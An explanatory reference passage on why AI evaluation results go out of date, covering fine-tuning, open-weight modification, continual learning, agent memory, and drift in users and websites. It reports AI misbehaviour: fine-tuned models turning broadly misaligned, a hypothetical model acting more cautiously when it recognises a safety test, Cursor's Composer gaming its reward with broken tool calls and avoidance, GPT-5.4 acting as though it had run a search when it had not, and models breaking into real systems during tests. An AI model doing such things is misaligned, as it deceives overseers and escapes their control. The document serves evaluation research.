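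Suppose the coding assistant's 72% came from 100 tasks, and the firm that tested it in January recorded the cause of all 28 failures. The model ran out of context in 12, lacked the documentation for a new library in 6, and reasoned wrongly in 10. In April the vendor adds compaction. If this fixed all 12 context failures, the score would rise to 84%, so the firm needs to retest a claim that the assistant solves fewer than 80% of the tasks, but not a claim that it solves fewer than 90%. If the vendor also adds web search, which could fix the 6 documentation failures, the score could reach 90%, and the firm has to retest the second claim too.

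These are estimates, because a task can have a second obstacle, as with the Qwen model that ran out of context on tasks it would have failed anyway. A harness that makes many attempts and tests each one might also solve some of the 10 tasks that failed because of reasoning. The firm can check by running just the 12 affected tasks in the new harness. It should also rerun them in the old one, since a few will probably succeed the second time by luck.

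For the bank, which needs the assistant to keep working, the firm would instead check whether the new version has removed or changed something that the 72 successes depended on. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that updates to context management, and to the part of the harness that communicates with the model, were the most likely to make results worse. In every example of a decline they documented, the update had passed the project's automated checks.

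## Fine-tuning, memory and learning after release

A new harness gets more out of the same model, but a model can also take in new information after testing. The bank might train the coding assistant's model on its own code, or let the assistant keep notes between sessions. The vendor might retrain the model on what customers accept and reject. These changes differ in what they alter, who knows about them and how easily someone can undo them.

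| Kind of change | What it alters | Who knows | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through a provider's API | One customer's version of the model | The customer and the provider | Yes, by going back to the original model while the provider still offers it |
| Modifying open weights | Any downloaded copy | Often only the person who did it | The copy's owner can download the original again, but the developer can't recall altered copies |
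| Weight updates learned from use | The weights that serve all users | The vendor | The vendor can restore an old snapshot, but can't reliably remove a single lesson |
| Stored memory and retrieval | The text that the harness gives the model | The vendor, and the user if the product shows it | Yes, by clearing everything, though removing one influence is harder |

Small fine-tuning changes are hard to detect from a model's answers, so outsiders mostly depend on whoever made the change to tell them.

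### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves each original matrix of weights, W, as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training less than 1% of a model's weights is often enough for large gains on a task, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). Because W doesn't change, removing BA restores the original model.

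Training on one task can also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues and other researchers showed that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples are few or harmless (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *DataShield* (2026) compares models' internal activity before and after harmless fine-tuning. Afterwards, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply.

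The size of this effect depends on how researchers measure it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, and one of the smaller ones was safer. Some of the apparent loss of safety was measurement error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered unsafe questions the same way, and the automated judge rated many of those letters unsafe.

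In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. An OpenAI team, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, while matching datasets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

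Turner and colleagues found the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite their result that models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. The datasets are small too. Turner's set of bad medical advice has 7,049 examples. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reuses it to compare full and low-rank fine-tuning.

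When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in the fine-tuning data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. If the bank fine-tuned the assistant on old code with a few security flaws, the share of bad examples would probably be well below 75%. But Wang and colleagues warn that data below these shares is not necessarily safe. When 5% of the data was bad, a pattern of internal activity that they associate with toxic characters had already strengthened, although the misalignment score was still zero.

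Domingues and colleagues measured how much the effect varies between models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out any test question on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

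Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has a Δ of 0.5, because it has covered half the distance to 100%. The table gives each model's average shift and the change in its average score on three general capability benchmarks.

| Model | Average shift in behaviour (Δ) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
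| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

In six of the eight models, capability barely changed, although behaviour shifted substantially in most of them. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the behavioural shift was close to zero, so the bad answers caused the larger shifts. Some of Ministral's large shift may come from lost capability. The tiny shift in Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual architecture, because low-rank fine-tuning left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

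A short test can miss these shifts. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight questions, and models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on it on average, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the longer test. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which of its answers would later go wrong. That might eventually help testers decide what to test first.

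If the bank fine-tunes the assistant, the January results on general skills may still be roughly right, but the assistant's behaviour needs a new test that includes subjects unrelated to code.

A customer who dislikes the fine-tuned model can go back to the original, but one who wants to keep the new skill has to repair the fine-tuned version. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well on the general questions, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data only partly restored the behaviour of a model that works with images.

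### Testing an open-weight model for future modification

Most modification of open weights is ordinary product development. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Someone with harmful aims can do the same, and the original developer can't stop them once the weights are public. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore argues that a rigorous risk assessment of an open-weight release should include feasible modifications by a malicious party. (Laws also have to settle when a modified model counts as a new one, which is a separate question.)

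OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that almost never refused requests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology (with web browsing) and in cybersecurity. They did not release any of these versions.

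They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown what the weights could do. Across OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, however, the modified model beat o3 on only one, by one point. In tests with the outside organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

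The cybersecurity training achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models, including o3, solved any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

That conclusion contains two claims, and time affects them differently. The first is that gpt-oss added little to the biological capabilities already available from other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not modify those other models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what the other models could do, which makes the claim more likely to hold. It also becomes more likely to hold as stronger open models are released, because they leave gpt-oss with less to add. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still bring open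 models to a dangerous level of capability.

Later methods could overturn the other claim, that nobody could bring gpt-oss up to High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and covered some skills poorly, that their harnesses were basic, and that they did not put back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also traced most of the cybersecurity failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and giving up too early. A better harness can fix some such failures.

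Cheaper computing would also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking exercises. They thought needing that many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but a well-funded attacker could run the attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws.

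The study is strong evidence of what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The weights will stay available, so the period of analysis has no natural end, and someone needs to repeat the attempt as methods improve.

### Weights that update from use

Outside evaluators usually test a frozen model, which ensures that they test the same model users get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that learning during deployment breaks it. If a model's weights change as it serves people, a practice called continual learning, the evaluators' report gradually stops describing the model in use.

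The Oxford essay imagines an assistant called CodeBot that passes its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and respond more cautiously to it. All of this could happen without anyone attacking the model. Constant retesting would not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too.

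The essay suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it is evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what the model learned from each update. Its author thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still a long way off for frontier models. However, one specialised product was already close to it.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains it on the suggestions that users accept or reject. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

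0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the probability that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely. Rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

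In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its agent for larger coding tasks. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

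Learning from users also produced unwanted changes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model's editing rate had begun to fall sharply, and changed the reward. A measurement of how often Composer completes an edit could have gone out of date within days.

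Cursor still freezes each version, tests it for significant declines, and only then releases it. The company follows the Oxford sequence internally, but repeats it several times a day, which is far too fast for an outside firm. At one version every five hours, there could be more than 800 versions between January and July.

Frequent tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a test can't detect a loss smaller than half a point, and the company compares each version only with the one before. Twenty such losses in a row could lower the score by up to ten points without any comparison detecting them. A company can catch the decline by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, which is how the Oxford proposal for a limit on drift would work.

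### How far memory differs from learning in the weights

The Oxford essay distinguishes memory from continual learning. When an assistant recalls a user's name or looks up a document, it reads stored text, which someone can delete if it is harmful, and its weights stay the same. Continual learning changes the weights, and nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. The essay compares the attempt to brain surgery.

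Memory can still change what an agent does. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. A test on the assistant's first day could not have found this problem, because it had not yet stored any patient's notes.

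Measuring the effect takes some care. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, harmful replies accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory. The emails themselves had become more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. To isolate memory, the researchers replayed the first ℓ interactions, froze the memory at that point, and asked a fixed set of questions without saving the answers. They then asked the same questions with no memory. They counted a violation only if the reply was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from something stored. The violation rate at ℓ is

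q(ℓ) = violations caused by memory / questions asked

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two simulated offices, each with about 4,000 harmless interactions. With designs that searched the whole history, q typically rose as the memory grew, and reached 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulated offices. With a design that used only recent messages, q stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers had chosen questions that tended to cause trouble, so ordinary users would see lower rates. Randomly chosen questions gave the same upward trend at a lower level.

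The pattern also appeared in agents that work on a developer's computer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave such agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes and 20 everyday tasks in which the agent could expose a password or key. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tried, the exposure rate rose with the amount of memory. The rate also varied by platform, with GPT-5.4's levelling off at 0.10 on one and reaching 0.30 on another.

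Irrelevant memories can also affect how an agent uses its tools. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of the user's private life. In one task, the agent was supposed to check a large product catalogue before merging it, and a memory that the user liked to skim novels could lead it to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one. Depending on the model, such memories moved 38% to 83% of the important settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

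Dabas and colleagues built their 105 scenarios to produce as much of this drift as possible, so the figures describe a bad case rather than a typical one. Real tools also have this weakness. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 publicly listed tools as having settings that could drift. When the researchers tried to cause drift, they succeeded in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

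Memory is therefore part of the configuration under test, even though it isn't part of the weights. It also differs between users. After six months, two of the bank's programmers might get different behaviour from the same model in the same harness because their assistants have stored different notes.

The Oxford essay's argument about undoing the change is stronger, at least if someone clears the whole memory. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an agent that worked under an altered prompt and stored 50 items in memory. Restoring the old prompt left its answers almost as far from the original answers as before. Clearing the memory as well made the model's input byte-for-byte identical to the original, so nothing the agent had stored could still affect its answers.

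Removing a single influence is harder, because many systems summarise what they store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a summary that combined one employee's £15,000 severance payment with another's £25,000. The assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting either original email would not have corrected the summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can make stored facts less and less accurate, and that an agent may save a clumsy workaround as its normal procedure.

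A vendor that has kept an old snapshot of a model's weights can restore it to undo everything learned since, just as a user can clear an agent's memory. In both cases, it is hard to remove one bad lesson while keeping the useful ones. Memory is easier to repair because people can read it and search it for the cause of a problem, but that doesn't justify treating an agent with memory as fixed.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on what an agent may write to memory, keep, retrieve and delete, but acknowledges that nobody has established how common these failures are in deployed systems. Evaluators could use Al-Tawaha's method to set the range of memory sizes their findings cover. If the January firm tested the assistant with an empty memory and with 1,000 and 4,000 stored interactions, it could state that its findings held at those sizes for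 the kind of work it had simulated. Once the bank's programmers passed 4,000 interactions, they would know the report no longer applied.

### Retesting after a delay and without supports

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes a different check on whether a result lasts. It is about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, but its method would suit most capability tests. The evaluator runs the test once, then again after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, each time in a new session that carries nothing over. The evaluator also weakens or removes the system's supports, for example by shortening its context window, corrupting part of its database or disconnecting its tools.

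Reynolds illustrates this with two invented systems that both score 80% at retrieving information. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Invented system | Full support | Weakened support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps facts in a long context window | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| B: uses a database to improve its answers | 80% | 70% | 65% |

A single test would rate the two systems equally. In Reynolds's terms, system A's support replaces an ability the system lacks, while system B's extends an ability the system has. The suggested test is to weaken the support in steps. If the support is useful, the score should drop by less than 20 points at each step, while a drop of more than 30 points at the first step suggests that the support was replacing a missing ability.

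For new information, Reynolds suggests teaching the system a set of items and measuring how much of each it retains. If s₀ is the score on an item straight after teaching, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores after each of three delays, retention is the average of s₁/s₀, s₂/s₀ and s₃/s₀, with each ratio capped at 1. A system that scores 90% at first and then 72%, 45% and 18% has ratios of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so its retention is 0.5. Reynolds doesn't yet know what a good figure would be, because nobody has measured enough systems, and offers all the thresholds as starting points.

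If a model's weights are frozen and two tests both start with an empty context, waiting a day between them can't make the model forget anything. Reynolds imagines a model whose score on reasoning problems falls from 70% to 30% after a day. Under those conditions, a fall that large would mean that the provider had changed something or that the first test had included help that the second did not. A delay by itself is useful only for testing systems that store what they learn or for checking whether the provider has changed the system.

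The January firm could separate these causes by testing the assistant with and without its memory and tools on the first day, and repeating both tests a week later. Suppose it scores 72% with them and 60% without them at first. The memory and tools then account for 12 points of the score. If the score without them falls a week later by more than chance would explain, the model or its serving software has probably changed. If only the score with them falls, the firm should look for a change in the memory or tools.

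Reynolds wants regulators to base their decisions on the score with weakened or minimal supports. That would be a mistake for some claims, such as those about the whole product the bank will use or the most a criminal could do with it. The score without supports is most useful as a warning of how far performance could fall if one of them disappeared.

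## Changes in users, tasks and surroundings

Suppose the vendor of the coding assistant leaves the weights, serving software, harness, tools and budget unchanged between January and July, and the assistant keeps no memory between sessions. It could still do worse at the bank in July, because people may ask for different things, the correct answer to the same request may change, or the websites and software it works with may change.

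The first two of these have standard names. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes data drift as a change in the distribution of inputs, and concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and desired outputs. If x is a request and y is its correct answer, data drift changes P(x) and concept drift changes P(y | x). Zhou notes that drift can significantly reduce the accuracy of clinical prediction models unless someone regularly recalibrates or revalidates them.

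Changes in surroundings matter most for agents, because agents have to act on their surroundings. When a hotel website moves its search box, the request and the right booking stay the same, but the steps needed to make the booking change.

### Shifts in what people ask for

An average score depends on how common each type of task is:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of requests that are of type 1, and p₁ is the system's success rate on them. Suppose 60% of the tasks in the January test were bug fixes and 40% were new features. The assistant succeeded on 80% of the bug fixes and 60% of the new features, so its score was 72%. By July the bank's programmers trust the assistant more, and 80% of their requests are for new features. The assistant now succeeds on 64% of requests, though its success rate on each type of task has not changed.

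If the January firm had published both success rates, the bank could have calculated the 64% itself. This correction works only for types of request that the firm tested, and only if the tasks within each type stay about as hard.

Usually only the provider can see what people ask a commercial model. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often GPT-5-series models misbehaved in ChatGPT from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so it isn't clear how much of the variation came from users.

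### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, they grade real replies the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

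Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, and the researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The tests on earlier releases were retrospective.

In the main result, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes (92%) in the rate of disallowed content, counting only changes of at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 (54%). Three of its six misses were ties on extremist content, where it found no unsafe replies from either model. With smaller changes included, the gap was much narrower, at 20 of 27 (74%) for Deployment Simulation and 16 of 27 (59%) for the standard test.

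It was harder to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the actual rate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but was no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

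OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

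To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversations, one from when GPT-5.2 was deployed and one from when GPT-5.4 was. The model and the simulation were the same both times, so any difference came from the conversations. They found that most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. Without those flaws, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

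This is one of the few direct measurements of data drift with the model held fixed. The two sets of conversations were only about two to three months apart. A 2.5-fold change would be enough to make some claims false. For example, if a test found a behaviour in 1 of every 20,000 replies, a 2.5-fold increase would raise the rate to 1 in 8,000, and the claim that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 would no longer be true.

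Older conversations gave worse forecasts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Age can't account for all of that difference, because WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access.

Deployment Simulation measures how often behaviours occur, not what the model can do, so a low forecast for a harmful behaviour is no evidence that a determined user couldn't produce it. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

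The forecasts depend on future requests resembling recent ones. Williams and colleagues list several things that could change the requests, including world events, seasonal changes and new tools that connect to the model. Their ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to a customer like the bank.

### When the correct answers change

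Concept drift can make a system wrong even when people's requests stay the same. Suppose the makers of a software library remove a function in May. A patch that calls it was correct in January but fails in July. If the assistant's model learned the old version in training and doesn't look up the new one, it will keep writing the same patch.

The answer key can also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent that works from images of web pages, examined 100 public tasks on live websites. In 13 of them, an agent that read the current page correctly would have failed, because the site's data had changed or because the reference answer used a different definition from the site's. For example, a figure for global warming potential can cover 20 years or 100.

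*WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot as evidence for each reference answer, so that a later evaluator could see whether the agent or the reference answer was out of date. The AssistantBench benchmark avoids the problem by including only questions whose answers don't change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that this rules out tasks that need up-to-date information, which are a common reason for giving an agent web access.

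### When websites change

WebVoyager, a widely used test of web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues had two people check every task. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, and many of those dates had passed.

Evaluators usually move a task's dates forward, but this can change the task's difficulty. An agent that must click through a calendar month by month needs more steps to reach a distant date than a near one. Akkil and colleagues therefore replaced fixed dates with relative ones, so the start date in the Bali task is always 20 days after the test.

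Other tasks became impossible when sites removed features, and evaluators disagreed about which tasks to drop. The table shows some of the results Akkil and colleagues collected.

| Agent | Tasks used | Who judged success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | People | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Software, with a full human check | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Software | 85.8% |
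| Browser Use | 588 | Software, with human correction of failures | 89% |
| OpenAI's Operator | Not stated, some removed | Not stated | 87% |

Dropping tasks from a benchmark can raise an agent's score substantially even if the agent hasn't changed. An agent that completes 500 of 643 tasks scores 78%, but if 55 tasks it failed are dropped, it scores 85% (500 of 588). Akkil and colleagues argue that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed were merely difficult. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains web agents, follows Browser Use's selection in leaving out 55 tasks, which it describes as outdated and not fixable by changing dates. Unless evaluators publish the evidence for each removal, readers can't tell whether scores rose because agents improved or because the test got easier.

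Akkil and colleagues then tested Operator on their revised set of 535 tasks, and it succeeded on 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. The revised test had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, required the agent to stay on a named site and used stricter scoring rules, so the gap doesn't show that the web had become harder for Operator.

Sites also respond differently depending on who visits and from where. ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page depending on the user's location, and some sites block visitors that look automated. In *WebFovea*'s tests, 16 of the 100 tasks used sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores from the same agent on the same day.

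Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark published in 2023, and found that within a few years 47% had become invalid or had an outdated reference route. An agent may still complete a task with an outdated route by finding another one, but a test that compares the agent's steps with the old route will give the wrong result.

Unlike these studies, *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolates the effect of a changing site on a fixed model. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs, most of which imitate successive eras of the web. The content and the 231 goals stay the same across designs.

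When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable parts, it succeeded on between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the website's design. When it read the page's code instead, it succeeded on between 20.4% and 27.8%. People scored about 97% on every design. A website redesign could therefore be a material change for an agent that works from images but not for one that reads the code, even if both use the same weights.

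Ishmam and Marino also fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest design alone and then tested it on newer ones without further training.

| Design, from oldest to modern | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on design 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The fine-tuned model lost more than half its success rate as the designs moved away from the one it had learned, while the original model changed little. A version trained on all five designs did much better, scoring 29.7% on a sixth design it had never seen, compared with 23.0% for the original. So how quickly a fixed model's performance declines depends partly on how narrow its training was. Fine-tuning the assistant on the bank's current internal tools may make it worse at using their replacements.

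The models tested are small open models with low scores, and the designs cover decades of change, so the drop over six months on a real site would probably be much smaller. The experiment is better evidence about which agents are sensitive to design changes than about how fast their performance declines.

### Frozen and live test environments

Evaluators can keep a website the same between tests by using a frozen copy. Every model then faces the same conditions regardless of when it is tested, but the copy leaves out parts of the live site. Xue and colleagues describe tests that use saved pages, where the agent can follow only the route that someone recorded. Working replicas let the agent explore, but they are so hard to build that tests using them cover few sites. *WebHarbor* (2026) warns that a replica can look right and still lack correct search, booking or account functions.

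Live sites have all these functions, though a test may not use them. *WebHarbor* notes that live benchmarks rarely include tasks that require logging in, though many everyday requests do. A live test can therefore have realistic pages but tasks that don't reflect what people use agents for. *WebForge* (2026) argues that no existing benchmark is at once highly realistic, reproducible and easy to scale up.

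Recording a live system and replaying it is a compromise. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) recorded each call and its result as agents completed tasks on 121 live tool servers, which give agents access to things like databases and web services. It then tested 24 models on 750 tasks against the recordings. A model passes if it produces the required effects, even if it makes the calls in a different order or makes extra ones.

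But a call that isn't in the recording returns an error, so a model that finds a new route fails. Kamiński and colleagues accept this because live scoring would make results depend on when the test ran. These failures may become more common, since later models could be more likely to find routes the recording agent never took. To detect drift, the researchers periodically rerun the original solutions on the live servers and flag tasks that no longer work.

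Williams and colleagues went further and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They needed this for coding agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they were trying to forecast. They gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. With these aids, an AI judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% without them. The researchers had tuned the simulator against the same judge, so a different judge might find the simulated runs easier to identify.

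A test environment may also be less isolated than its evaluators assume. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) both describe tests with the security firm Irregular in which models broke into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic writes that checking every access path beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends checking again before each run, because someone may since have registered a real website under a fictional target's name.

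A frozen test is suitable for comparing models, but it could mislead the bank, which wants to know whether the assistant works now. If the test used the January version of the software library, the assistant could keep scoring 72% while its patches failed at the bank.

Live tests can also support comparisons if all the systems run at about the same time. *RMSWeb* does this because scores drift when sites change. Rerunning the archived January version helps too, as it does when the test changes. Suppose the assistant scored 60% on live sites in January. In July, the firm runs the archived version and the current one in the same week, and they score 52% and 58%. Apart from chance, the changed sites lowered the old version's score by 8 points, and the vendor's updates added 6. Someone who compared only the 60% with the 58% would conclude that little had changed.

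## Estimating how long a result stays valid

A January result on the coding assistant could stop holding because the provider replaced the model in March, or because customers had built much better harnesses by June. A replacement is a sudden change on an unknown date, while better harnesses gradually raise what the model can do. They need different estimates of the validity period, which is how long a reader can rely on a result at a stated level of confidence. The two models below for estimating this period are simple illustrations made for this reference. Nobody has tested them against the history of real evaluations, and they are most useful for showing which numbers an evaluator would need.

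### Sudden changes

Suppose that condition i, such as the serving software, changes λᵢ times a year on average, and that a share pᵢ of those changes is material to the claim. If changes arrive at random, at a steady rate and independently of each other, the chance that no material change has happened by time T is

P(no material change by T) = exp(−T Σ λᵢpᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the conditions. An evaluator who will tolerate a chance α of a material change can turn this round to get the validity period:

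T = −ln(1 − α) / Σ λᵢpᵢ

The best-documented rate is the 0.86 detected changes per endpoint per year that Chauvin and colleagues found by monitoring APIs hourly. If every one of those changes were material and nothing else changed, a result would have a 93% chance of still holding after one month and a 65% chance after six, so the bank that reads a January report in July would have about a one in three chance of reading an outdated result. The chance of a material change would reach 10% in about 45 days.

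If only one change in five is material, the 10% point moves out to about seven months. The share p therefore matters as much as the rate λ, but it is much less certain because the monitoring didn't measure effects on capability. An evaluator could estimate p by rerunning the test after each detected change, but a precise estimate would take many changes. If one of the first five were material, the 95% interval for p would still run from under 1% to about 72%.

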